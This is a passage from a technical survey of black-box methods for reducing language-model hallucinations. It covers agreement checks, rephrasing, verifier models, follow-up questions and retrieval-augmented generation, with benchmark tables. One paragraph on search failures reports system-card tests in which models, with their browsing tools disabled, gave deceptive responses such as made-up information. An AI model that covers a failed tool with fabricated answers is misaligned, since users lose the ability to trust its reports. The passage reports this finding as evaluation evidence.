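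So the same level of agreement meant very different things for different models. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this partly to the judging, since the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to recognise consistent answers, and they suggest using a stronger model as the judge. A judge that treats "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as different people lowers the agreement on a right answer and causes a needless abstention. Before trusting a judge, a user can check its verdicts by hand on a few dozen pairs of answers.

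The rule also reduced errors by a smaller proportion on harder questions. Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 22% to 13% on TriviaQA and from 56% to 44% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts.

### Comparing direct and step-by-step answers

Repeated samples of one prompt may share a mistake caused by the prompt. Madhwal and colleagues instead compared answers a model reached in two ways. One of their questions is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The model answers it directly, then answers it again as a series of smaller questions: which countries were founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. If the two final answers differ in meaning, the system withholds its answer.

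The test covered nine models and 1,433 multi-step questions from six benchmarks. The steps improved the accuracy of older and smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B on one benchmark. They barely improved GPT-5.1's accuracy, but disagreement between its two answers was a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

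| Benchmark | Error rate of direct answers | Coverage with the check | Errors withheld | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15% | 89% | 63% | 6% |
| Mintaka | 14% | 94% | 32% | 10% |
| FRAMES | 28% | 79% | 52% | 17% |
| CRAG | 35% | 82% | 40% | 26% |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 65% | 59% | 29% |

When GPT-5.1's direct and step-by-step answers disagreed, both were wrong about 67% of the time. Only the step-by-step answer was right in 15% of these cases, and only the direct answer in 18%. Switching to the step-by-step answer would therefore correct about as many answers as it spoiled, so abstaining is better.

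Madhwal and colleagues conclude that this check beats repeated sampling, but their evidence is mixed. At the best level for each model, repeated sampling withheld 55% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors, compared with 88% for the two-route check. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models in that comparison, repeated sampling did better, with 68% against 55%. The paper's main measure, F1, also overstates how well any check works on a weak model. It combines the share of errors withheld with the share of abstentions that fell on errors. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 88% of the questions in this comparison, so abstaining every time would have scored 0.94, higher than the two-route check's 0.92.

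The method works only if the question can be broken into steps, unlike a question about someone's birthday, and the breakdown is correct. The researchers verified theirs by hand. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the breakdowns, 103 of the 120 they inspected were valid. The method used about 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 6.5 times for seven samples and a judge.

### Errors that every sample repeats

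In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" and it repeatedly gave the wrong answer. An agreement check would have given that answer a perfect score and accepted it.

Agreement measures how strongly a model favours one answer, which may be wrong. For example, a misconception may be common in the model's training text, or the wording of the question may push every sample towards the same mistake. Yes-or-no questions are especially risky because all wrong samples give the same answer. GPT-4.1 also made high-agreement errors on GPQA, so the problem extends beyond old models and simple arithmetic.

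Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite failure in their SAC3 experiments. At temperature zero, ChatGPT correctly answered whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong. An agreement check would have withheld the correct answer because sampling had introduced errors.

### Rephrasing the question

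SAC3's first remedy is to have a model rephrase the question several ways. A second prompt removes any version whose meaning has changed. The model then answers each remaining version, and a judge compares those answers with the answer to the original question. The judge also needs the questions, because "yes" to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" agrees with "no" to "Is pi at least 3.2?".

In one example, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed that 3691 is not a prime number and gave false divisors. When asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", it correctly said yes. Rewording the question revealed an error that repeating it had not. This works even if the second answer is also wrong, as long as it differs from the first.

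Zhang and colleagues tested rephrasing on 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about senators, pairing each with a wrong answer they had written. Asking GPT-3.5 the same question ten times detected 48% of the wrong answers about primes and 30% of those about senators. Asking ten rephrased versions detected 93% and 97%, respectively.

Those figures almost certainly overstate the benefit. Every number in the first set was prime, so a model that said "yes" to any rephrased question would have exposed every false "no". The answer to every senator question was "no", which creates the same problem in reverse. The more realistic test used open-ended questions and checked answers that GPT-3.5 had generated. Rephrasing raised AUROC from 74% to 81% on HotpotQA questions and from 71% to 77% on questions people had typed into Google. With GPT-4, the gain was about 7 points on both. Most of the gain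 came from the first few rephrasings, and the researchers suggest that two to four are enough.

Withholding an answer when samples disagree is worth a few extra calls, but it misses many errors. If a model has learned that Toronto is the capital of Canada, it is likely to give that answer however the question is worded.

### Asking a second model

A second model may not make the same mistake as the first. In the SAC3 experiments, Zhang and colleagues also asked Guanaco-33B, a small open model, the rephrased questions and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's. Compared with rephrasing alone, this raised AUROC from 81% to 88% on HotpotQA but lowered it from 77% to 73% on the Google questions. On the senator questions, the comparison with Guanaco detected only 46% of the wrong answers because Guanaco declined to answer many of the questions. An abstention provides no evidence either way, so a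 user has to decide in advance how to treat it.

Xue and colleagues tested the remedy more systematically, using 20 pairings of five open models on three sets of factual questions. In each pairing, a verifier answered the same questions as the main model, only so that their answers could be compared. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, AUROC rose by up to about 10 points on two of the sets and 7 on the third. Even a verifier weaker than the main model helped, provided that its answers were given less weight than the main model's own consistency.

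To reduce the number of verifier calls, Xue and colleagues propose asking the verifier only when agreement among the main model's samples is moderate. The check accepts answers with high agreement and withholds those with very low agreement. Sending the verifier about 40% to 49% of the questions achieved 70% of the possible gain, but achieving 95% required sending about 72% to 87%. This may be partly because repeated errors produce high agreement, so the method never sends them to the verifier. A user who worries mainly about errors like the one about pi would do better to use the verifier on answers with high agreement instead.

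Goel and colleagues combined both remedies in a system called Finch-Zk. It sends varied versions of the prompt to several models, splits the original response into sentences, and has a judge mark each sentence as supported, contradicted or neither by each sample. On FELM, it caught 53% of faulty responses, about the same share as SelfCheckGPT, but raised fewer false alarms. About 84% of the responses it flagged were faulty, compared with 74% for SelfCheckGPT. Finch-Zk's figure fell to 77% when the researchers drew all the samples from one model.

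Changing the judge in Finch-Zk made a bigger difference than adding models. With Llama 4 Scout as the judge, Finch-Zk caught 81% of the faulty responses, and 73% of the responses it flagged were faulty. On a limited budget, it is probably worth comparing a few judges before paying for more samples.

Finch-Zk then rewrites the flagged sentences instead of withholding them. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of about eight questions, which could be due to chance. Accuracy did not improve without the other models.

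The researchers also gave a model explanations of the right answers and had it grade the full responses, but one result looks wrong. When Llama 4 Maverick did the rewriting, the grader marked 90% of the responses as accurate, yet only 75% had the right option. A response with the wrong final answer can't be fully accurate, so the grader must have been too lenient with the rewritten text. With ten samples, detection alone cost 36 times as much as a single response. The cheapest version, which used three samples and judged all the sentences together, cost about eight times as much.

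Whether a second model helps depends largely on how often it repeats the first one's errors. None of these three studies measured that rate, though Goel and colleagues warn that agreement between models may amplify biases they share. Suppose 100 answers have passed an agreement check and 40 of them are wrong, as in the worked example with repeated errors, and a second model confirms 90% of the right answers. If it also confirms 10% of the wrong ones by repeating the same errors, about 7% of the answers it confirms are wrong. If it repeats half of the wrong ones, about 27% are.

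A second model can repeat a high share of the errors that the main model makes in nearly every sample. On Colombian law, for example, different models made some of the same errors. A user can measure this share by collecting 50 such errors from the main model and counting how many the second model repeats.

### Follow-up questions

A user can also ask the model to check its answer instead of repeating the question. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced a routine for this, Chain-of-Verification, in 2023. The model drafts a response, writes questions to test the draft's claims, answers them, and uses the answers to revise the draft. The method suits long responses, which may contain a dozen claims to test.

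The follow-up questions work best when they are asked in a new conversation and don't contain the draft's answer. If the draft says that Toronto is the capital of Canada, the model is more likely to repeat the mistake when asked "Why was Toronto chosen as the capital of Canada?" than when asked "Which Canadian city is the seat of the national government?"

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow a similar routine. In one of their examples, the question is who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, and the model first answers Eisenhower. A follow-up asks which US leader held office in the year the strip began, and the model correctly answers Truman. Because the two answers conflict, the model abstains. This avoids a false statement but also withholds the correct answer.

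Users with black-box access can't fine-tune a model, but the fine-tuning results give some idea of what they are missing. After fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B gave 74.7 right and 10.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, barely better than the 74.0 and 11.3 it gave under the half-agreement rule. Llama-3.1-8B gave far more right answers than under that rule (75.8 instead of 58.4), but also more wrong ones (9.7 instead of 2.1).

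The researchers argue that a model can learn this kind of checking only in training, not from a prompt. Their evidence is weak because the prompts they tested inserted an unrelated question and answer before the real question. This disturbs the model and has little in common with Chain-of-Verification's targeted questions.

Madhwal and colleagues tested the simplest follow-up question on unmodified models. They showed each model the question and its own answer, asked whether it was sure the answer was correct, and withheld the answer if the model's reply was no. The table gives J for GPT-5.1, converted from the paper's AUROC figures.

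| Benchmark | "Are you sure?" | Direct and step-by-step answers disagree | Abstain if either check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CRAG | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| FRAMES | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Mintaka | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| MuSiQue | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Asking the model "Are you sure?" was usually the weaker check, because models often confirm their own errors. Llama-3.3-70B answered no for only 37% of its wrong answers on Bamboogle, while the two-route check withheld 90% of them. But the follow-up question did better on CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often reached the same wrong answer by both routes. The follow-up can catch some of these repeated errors, which comparing answers can't. Combining the two checks gave the highest J on five of the six benchmarks. The follow-up adds only about a quarter to the token count of a direct answer.

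## Supplying retrieved text and holding the model to it

Unlike warnings, votes and agreement checks, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply a fact the model never learned, such as a company's warranty terms, because it puts the missing text in the prompt.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One model searched for the passages most relevant to a question, and another, BART, wrote the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the best version got 44.5% right. The best closed-book model in the comparison, which answered without retrieving any text, got 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and BART had 400 million.

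That original version was not a black-box method. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned BART and part of the search model, and they combined the passages using probabilities:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is a retrieved passage and y is a possible answer. The system calculates the answer's probability given each passage, then adds these probabilities together, giving more weight to passages that better match the question. Users who can't see token probabilities instead put all the passages into one prompt and let the model weigh them.

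### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a firm that makes water pumps wants a chatbot to answer customers from its own documents. A customer asks, "How long is the guarantee on a reconditioned P40?"

Before anyone asks the model a question, the firm converts its manuals and policies to plain text, removes versions that no longer apply, and records the title and date of each document. A program then splits the text into passages, preferably at headings. A sentence such as "They carry a warranty of 12 months" is useless if the heading that identifies the pumps ends up in the previous passage. Copying the title and heading into every passage prevents this.

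The next step is to turn the question into a search query. The customer's own words may be good enough, but a follow-up such as "And the P60?" makes no sense without the earlier conversation. A model can rewrite it as a complete question and add words that the documents are likely to use, such as "warranty" when the customer wrote "guarantee".

There are two common ways to search. Keyword search looks for the words of the query. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a passage a higher score for containing rare words and for repeating them, with an adjustment for length. Embedding search compares meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that produces it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The program computes an embedding q for the query and one, d, for each passage, multiplies the numbers in matching positions, and adds up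 the products:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The search returns the passages with the highest scores. The firm computes the passage embeddings once and stores them, so each new question requires computing only one more embedding.

With the customer's original wording, keyword search finds the P40 manual but misses the warranty terms, which refer to "refurbished P-series pumps". Embedding search should find the terms, but it may also return pages about the P45, because the two product names are similar. Running both searches and merging the results guards against both mistakes.

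A reranker, a model that reads the question together with each passage, then sorts the merged results. This is more accurate than comparing embeddings made separately, but too slow for a whole collection. An ordinary LLM can rerank if the prompt asks it to choose the most useful passages. Reranking isn't always needed. Lewis and colleagues' system didn't use it, yet scored three points higher on Natural Questions than an earlier system that did.

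The program puts the best passages into a prompt like this:

> Answer the question using only the passages below. After each statement, give the letter of the passage that supports it and quote the words you relied on. If the passages don't contain the answer, reply "The documents don't say". If they disagree, give both versions and their dates.
>
> Passage A (Warranty terms, January 2026, "Refurbished P-series pumps"): They carry a warranty of 12 months from the date of delivery. Seals are excluded.
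>
> Passage B (Warranty terms, January 2026, "New pumps"): All new pumps carry a warranty of 24 months from the date of delivery.
>
> Passage C (P40 manual, March 2025, "Maintenance"): Replace the seals every 18 months.
>
> Question: How long is the guarantee on a reconditioned P40?

A good reply would be "12 months from the date of delivery, excluding the seals (Passage A: 'a warranty of 12 months from the date of delivery')." Ordinary code can check that the quoted words occur in Passage A, but not whether Passage A was the right one to use. An answer of 24 months with an exact quotation from Passage B would also pass.

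### When the passages don't contain the answer

If the customer asks about frost damage instead, none of the three passages helps. Without a rule for this case, the model may answer from memory, and the reader will probably assume the answer came from the documents.

Whether to forbid the model from answering from memory depends on how accurate its memory is. Let m be the chance that an answer from memory is right when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Forbidding such answers is better whenever m is below the usual threshold for answering, L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

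When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% of Natural Questions right. At that accuracy, answering from memory raises the expected score only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.13 points. A current model would do better, but its general closed-book accuracy is probably too high an estimate of m, because the training text often barely covered the subjects missing from the documents. If answers from memory are still worth having, the prompt can ask for them under a separate label, such as "Not in the documents".

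Models don't always obey a rule to answer only from the supplied text. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in the hallucination benchmark *HalluHard*, argue that sticking to a supplied text is largely a matter of following instructions, and so a poor measure of a model's general tendency to hallucinate. That distinction doesn't matter to users who only want grounded answers. They can test whether a model obeys the rule by taking questions that the pipeline answers correctly, deleting the relevant passages from the collection and asking again. Any answer other than "The documents don't say" then breaks the rule.

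The search can also fail. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers disabled the browsing tools that a task required or made them return errors. OpenAI's older o3 model gave a deceptive response, such as made-up information, in 61% of cases and GPT-5 in 11%. A program that catches the error and tells the user the search failed is safer than one that sends the model a prompt with no passages.

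### Which search, how many passages and how long

The clearest comparison of keyword and embedding search comes from Wizwand's leaderboard *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus*, which lists results for hard research questions on a fixed collection of documents. GPT-5 got 57.6% right with BM25 keyword search and 71.7% with an embedding model. It made about the same number of searches with each, but found 79% of the relevant documents with embeddings and 62% with BM25. These questions describe their subjects indirectly, which suits embeddings. Keyword search might work better on a collection full of part numbers, which is easy to test with a few dozen past questions.

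Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but it also adds irrelevant text. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with five or ten passages. *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), by Braintrust, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, compared up to 10 search results with up to 40 on 1,329 questions about news events. The larger set raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.2, the difference could have been due to chance.

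The extra results raised the share of questions whose expected answer appeared in the retrieved text by only about one percentage point, partly because many news sites republish the same report. Five to ten passages seem a reasonable starting point. If the first ten often lack the answer, a better query will probably help more than another 30 results.

There is less evidence on passage length. Short passages are easier to match to a question but more likely to cut off a condition or an exception. Lewis and colleagues used 100-word passages, which suited one-fact questions about Wikipedia articles. Fan and colleagues found search-engine snippets too short for checking claims in research papers and legal cases, because the evidence may be in a table or a footnote. Their program downloads the full text and keeps the most relevant blocks, up to about 1,500 words in total. A common compromise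 is to search short passages and then give the model the whole section around each match.

### One search or several

Some questions need more than one search. To find out which university a baseball player's younger brother attended, a program has to identify the brother first. Many services now let the model run its own searches, read the results and search again.

In Braintrust's test, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 91% of the time after one search, 90% after two, 77% after three and 49% after five or more. Kale's *Look It Up* (2025), updated with tests from August 2026, found the same pattern in models limited to two searches. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78% of the time when it searched once and 35% when it searched twice.

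Hard questions lead both to more searches and to more wrong answers, so these figures don't mean that the later searches did harm. The number of searches is still a useful warning sign, and a black-box user can often see it. At L = 3, for example, the answers that took GPT-5.6 Terra five searches fall well short of the 75% threshold. A program could stop after the third search and either try a very different query or abstain.

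### A closed collection or the open web

A closed collection contains only documents that someone has chosen, so the pump firm can delete its old warranty terms from it. The web covers far more subjects, but a search there has to find the right page among outdated and contradictory ones, which may include copies of the old terms on websites the firm doesn't control.

Errors often arise in that search. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI, in which six models with web search answered questions about the news. Finding the relevant reports was the weakest step. Kale likewise attributes most failures on recent facts to bad queries and badly chosen sources, and relatively few to misuse of the retrieved text.

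Web results can come from the search tool built into the model's service or from a separate one. On Kale's 288 questions about facts that had changed since the models' training, GPT-5 got 71.4% right with the built-in tool and 90.9% with a separate pipeline based on Google Search. The other three models gained 19 to 25 points. Braintrust found much smaller differences. You.com, a separate search service, beat the built-in tool by 3.7 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Kale's limit of two searches may have handicapped the built-in tools, and the models and questions also differed, so both options are worth trying.

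A separate tool also lets the user see exactly which passages went into the prompt. According to Braintrust, the built-in tools from OpenAI and Anthropic return the queries and the cited pages but not the passages the model read. That makes it hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad search or from misreading a good result.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of tool. *PaperAsk* (2025) tested how well models extract content from academic papers. Switching from OpenAI's built-in search to a custom tool improved GPT-4o by 13 points and GPT-5 by 5, but the gap between the models was larger. GPT-5 scored 88% to 92%, while GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, scored 39% to 51%. In Braintrust's test, the choice of model hardly mattered once all four models had the same search results, but all four were recent, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

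Controlled studies of private collections are scarce, probably because companies can't publish the documents. One comparison involves OpenScholar, a literature-review system that uses a specialist collection of research papers. According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, an extract from an article in *Nature*, OpenScholar scored 57% on questions that require surveying research, while GPT-5 with web access scored 55% and human scientists scored 54%. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the collection, because OpenScholar and GPT-5 are different systems, but it gives no sign that a specialist collection does much better than the open web when the relevant papers are online.

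The two-stage medical system described earlier gives a before-and-after comparison, but some of its gain may have come from having a second try. A second attempt without the added text would have shown how much.

### Whole documents in a long prompt

Current models accept prompts as long as a book, so a user with a few short documents can paste them in whole. If the pump firm's warranty terms run to four pages, including all four avoids the risk that a search will miss the relevant clause or that splitting the text will separate the clause from its heading. The drawbacks are that every question needs a longer prompt and the model has more irrelevant text to misread.

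Having the right document in the prompt doesn't ensure a grounded answer. In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), the model receives an instruction, a document and a request. Model judges disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. In results from Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 3 Pro passed on 69% of these tasks, compared with 74% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Failures include unhelpful responses as well as unsupported ones, so Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated on fewer than 31% of the tasks. Its closed-book accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better knowledge of the world evidently doesn't make a model better at keeping to a text.

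For a collection of thousands of documents, searching is the only option. A middle option is to search for the right document rather than the right passage, then supply the whole document. This works well for contracts and policies, where an exception may be many pages away from the rule it modifies.

### How much retrieval adds when the answer can be found

The clearest gain is on SimpleQA. In August 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card* reported that GPT-5's reasoning version, tested closed-book, answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Fan and colleagues report that the same version reached 95.1% accuracy with web search. Even if the model never abstained in that test, wrong answers fell from 40 to about 5 per 100 questions. None of the warning prompts or votes tested on SimpleQA reduced wrong answers by nearly as much.

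An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest possible score. The benchmark is also favourable to retrieval, because each question has one short, undisputed answer published online. Its questions and answers have been public since 2024, so a search might even return the answer key.

Because SimpleQA scores are already close to the maximum, tests from 2026 use other questions. Kale asked four models 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training. Braintrust asked about events between May and December 2025. Its figures with search come from runs that supplied up to ten results from You.com.

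| Model | Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Older facts (Kale) | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Older facts (Kale) | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Older facts (Kale) | 73.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | Older facts (Kale) | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | News from 2025 (Braintrust) | 2.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | News from 2025 (Braintrust) | 8.1% | 80.7% |
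| Claude Sonnet 5 | News from 2025 (Braintrust) | 24.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | News from 2025 (Braintrust) | 50.7% | 84.8% |

Search improved every model's accuracy, and the models with the lowest accuracy without it improved most. GLM-5.2 could answer almost no questions about these events on its own, but search brought it to within six points of GPT-5.6 Terra. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the new correct answers replaced false statements and how many replaced "I don't know".

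Kale found that search also inflated the models' stated confidence, so anyone who filters answers by confidence needs to choose a new cut-off after adding retrieval.

### When the model already knows the answer

Retrieval can help little when a model already makes few errors. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, about 1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong even without web access. In FActScore, the third test, models write biographies of notable people. The table combines two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

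| Share of claims that were wrong | GPT-5, no browsing | GPT-5, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, people, places and other objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

The benefit of browsing varies with the model and the subject. Browsing lowered GPT-5's rate of false claims by less than one percentage point on LongFact, and o3's by more than 18 points on biographies.

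How much search helps also depends on the age of the facts. In Braintrust's test, it added 53 points to GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on events eight or nine months old, but only 18 on events 14 to 16 months old. The model had evidently learned more about the older events in training.

*NanoKnow* (2026) gave small open models a passage known to contain the answer, so search quality could not affect the results. On Natural Questions, this multiplied the smallest model's accuracy by 2.4 and the largest's by 1.9. The same gain in percentage points is a smaller multiple of a higher starting accuracy, so the gain in points may have shrunk less than the multiple did. Still, even the largest of these models lacked many of the facts.

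A model that rarely guesses leaves retrieval few false statements to prevent. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model gave wrong answers to 4.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly, the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. At most about 2.3% of all its responses were therefore wrong. Retrieval could still be valuable for such a model, mainly by turning abstentions into answers.

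Letting the model decide when to search avoids some unnecessary searches. In Kale's test, GPT-5 mini was right on 94% of the older facts that it chose not to look up. Claude Haiku 4.5 was worse at deciding when to search. It was right on 79% of the older facts it didn't look up, about the same as when it searched once. With a model like that, it is safer to require a search for every factual question.

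Public documents tend to cover facts that models can already recall. *CLADE* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,800 facts about which diseases a drug treats or should not be used with. Without documents, the model got 65.7% right when the drug's Wikipedia article named the disease and 32.0% when it didn't. Some of that gap arises because the articles more often name the diseases that a drug officially treats, and questions about those are easier, but the model did better on the named facts in every category. Adding Wikipedia to the prompt would supply many facts that the model could already recall and leave out most of those it couldn't. A hospital's own drug database or a pump maker's warranty terms are more likely to contain what the model is missing.

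## Comparing and combining the methods on the same questions

I-CALM, a warning prompt, cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on PopQA by about 32 per 100 questions, mostly by replacing them with abstentions. Web search cut GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA by about 35 per 100 questions, replacing them with right answers. The models and questions also differed, so comparing the two reductions can't show which method is better.

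### Why gains from separate papers can't be ranked

Differences in the starting error rate alone can reverse a ranking of methods. A method that removes two-thirds of errors lowers a 45% error rate by 30 percentage points but a 6% rate by only four. A worse method can therefore easily show a larger gain if it is tested on a weaker model.

The same method can also lose many more right answers on one model than on another. When Altinisik and colleagues applied their half-agreement rule to the same TriviaQA questions, Gemma-2-9B lost three right answers per 100 questions and Qwen2.5-3B lost 41.

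A model can be equally accurate on two sets of questions that still suit different methods. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked older open models the same multiple-choice questions several times with small changes to the prompt. Llama2-13B-Chat got about a third of the questions right on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a medical test, but its choice changed at least once on about 22% of the TruthfulQA questions and 60% of the Med-HALT questions. The prompt changes differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, checking whether repeated answers agree would flag a much larger share of the questions on Med-HALT, a difference that the accuracy scores don't show.

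Papers also report different metrics, and the choice of metric can reverse a comparison, as it did for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

Xu, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Comparative Empirical Evaluation of Hallucination Mitigation Strategies in LLM-Based Text Generation*, compare four kinds of retrieval with three prompting methods, drawing "exclusively from published experimental results". They report that advanced retrieval improves factual precision by 10 to 25 points over naive baselines, and they derive a decision matrix for practitioners. They also note that nobody had compared these methods under unified conditions. Published results can't fill that gap, because an apparent difference between two methods may come from the different models the papers used.

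### A scoring rule and a second sample on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested two of the methods, separately and together, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt contained either the question alone or the question plus a scoring rule, with a penalty L of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for wrong answers. The rule expressed this penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, which at L = 3 was 75% credit for "I don't know". A small trial with the penalty itself in the prompt gave similar results.

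For the agreement check, the model answered each question twice, the minimum needed to compare answers. It then read the question and both answers and judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, the program returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know". Results without the check are averages over the same two answers, so sampling luck affects both sides of the comparison equally.

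Each model ran with default settings, so the results are a poor test of which model is best. It is also unclear whether one of the models was GPT-5, as named in the paper, or GPT-5.2, as listed in *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes published with the code. According to the notes, the experiments cost $2,778.56 in total, with individual models ranging from $154 for Claude Opus 4.5 to $950 for Grok 4.

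The paper gives each model's accuracy and its net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 with no scoring rule and no check, that is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44. The next table applies this to all four models, with figures per 100 questions before and after adding the check. Because the paper rounds its figures, the derived ones could be off by about a point.

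| Model, no scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and lost between 3 and 13 right answers per 100 questions. For every model, the trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. But all four models look worse with the check when judged on accuracy alone, and the researchers say this is why developers have little reason to adopt it.

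Claude Opus 4.5 benefited least from the check. It was already abstaining on a third of the questions, so it may have withheld many of its unstable answers before the check was applied. Each model also judged its own pair of answers, and a lenient judge would also reduce the benefit.

The second table shows what the scoring rule adds at L = 1, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Neither | Scoring rule only | Check only | Both |
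|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Using the rule and the check together was best for every model, but their gains mostly overlapped. For GPT-5, the rule alone added 13 points and the check alone added 23, but together they added 25 rather than 36. Grok 4 gained 24 points from both, although the separate gains sum to 39. The gains added up in full only for Gemini, where the rule contributed just three points.

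The overlap makes sense because both methods withhold uncertain answers. Once the rule has made GPT-5 abstain on a question, the check has no answer left to withhold. The rule also needs only one call, while the check needs three. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the rule worked about as well on its own.

At the harsher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt spelled out the scoring rule. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

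The check improved those scores too. Rescoring the answers that the models gave with the check but no scoring rule gives some idea of how much the check can help. At L = 3, Gemini would earn about 34 points per 100 questions, GPT-5 about zero, Grok 4 about −9 and Claude Opus 4.5 about −26. At L = 9, all four would score below zero, because a model breaks even at that penalty when 10% of the answers it gives are wrong, and 13% of Gemini's were.

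At L = 0, the prompt told the models to make their best guess. When the two sampled answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining, which raised accuracy by only one or two points. The second sample was far more useful for deciding when to abstain than for improving the answer.

### An early comparison of prompting, sampling and search

*Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates* (Barkley and van der Merwe, 2024) compared more methods, but on much weaker models. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The methods that sample repeatedly took five answers per question. The researchers ran each experiment three times but did no significance tests, so small differences mean little.

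Voting was the most accurate method on mathematics. At a temperature of 0.8, a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.4% for a single answer to 84.9%. Part of that gain only offset the harm from the high temperature, because a single answer at 0.2 scored 78.1%, about seven points below the vote.

Majority voting barely helped on trivia. In most cases the five samples were either all right or all wrong, so voting could not improve the answer. The table shows the trivia results per 100 questions at a temperature of 0.8, with penalised scores calculated from the paper's totals.

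| Method | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 60.0 | 40.0 | 20 | −60 |
| Majority vote | 61.6 | 38.4 | 23 | −53 |
| Debate between two copies of the model | 62.3 | 37.7 | 25 | −51 |
| One verification question | 45.9 | 20.6 | 25 | −16 |
| Answer only if all five samples agree | 47.1 | 10.0 | 37 | 17 |
| Web search snippets in the prompt | 65.9 | 34.1 | 32 | −37 |

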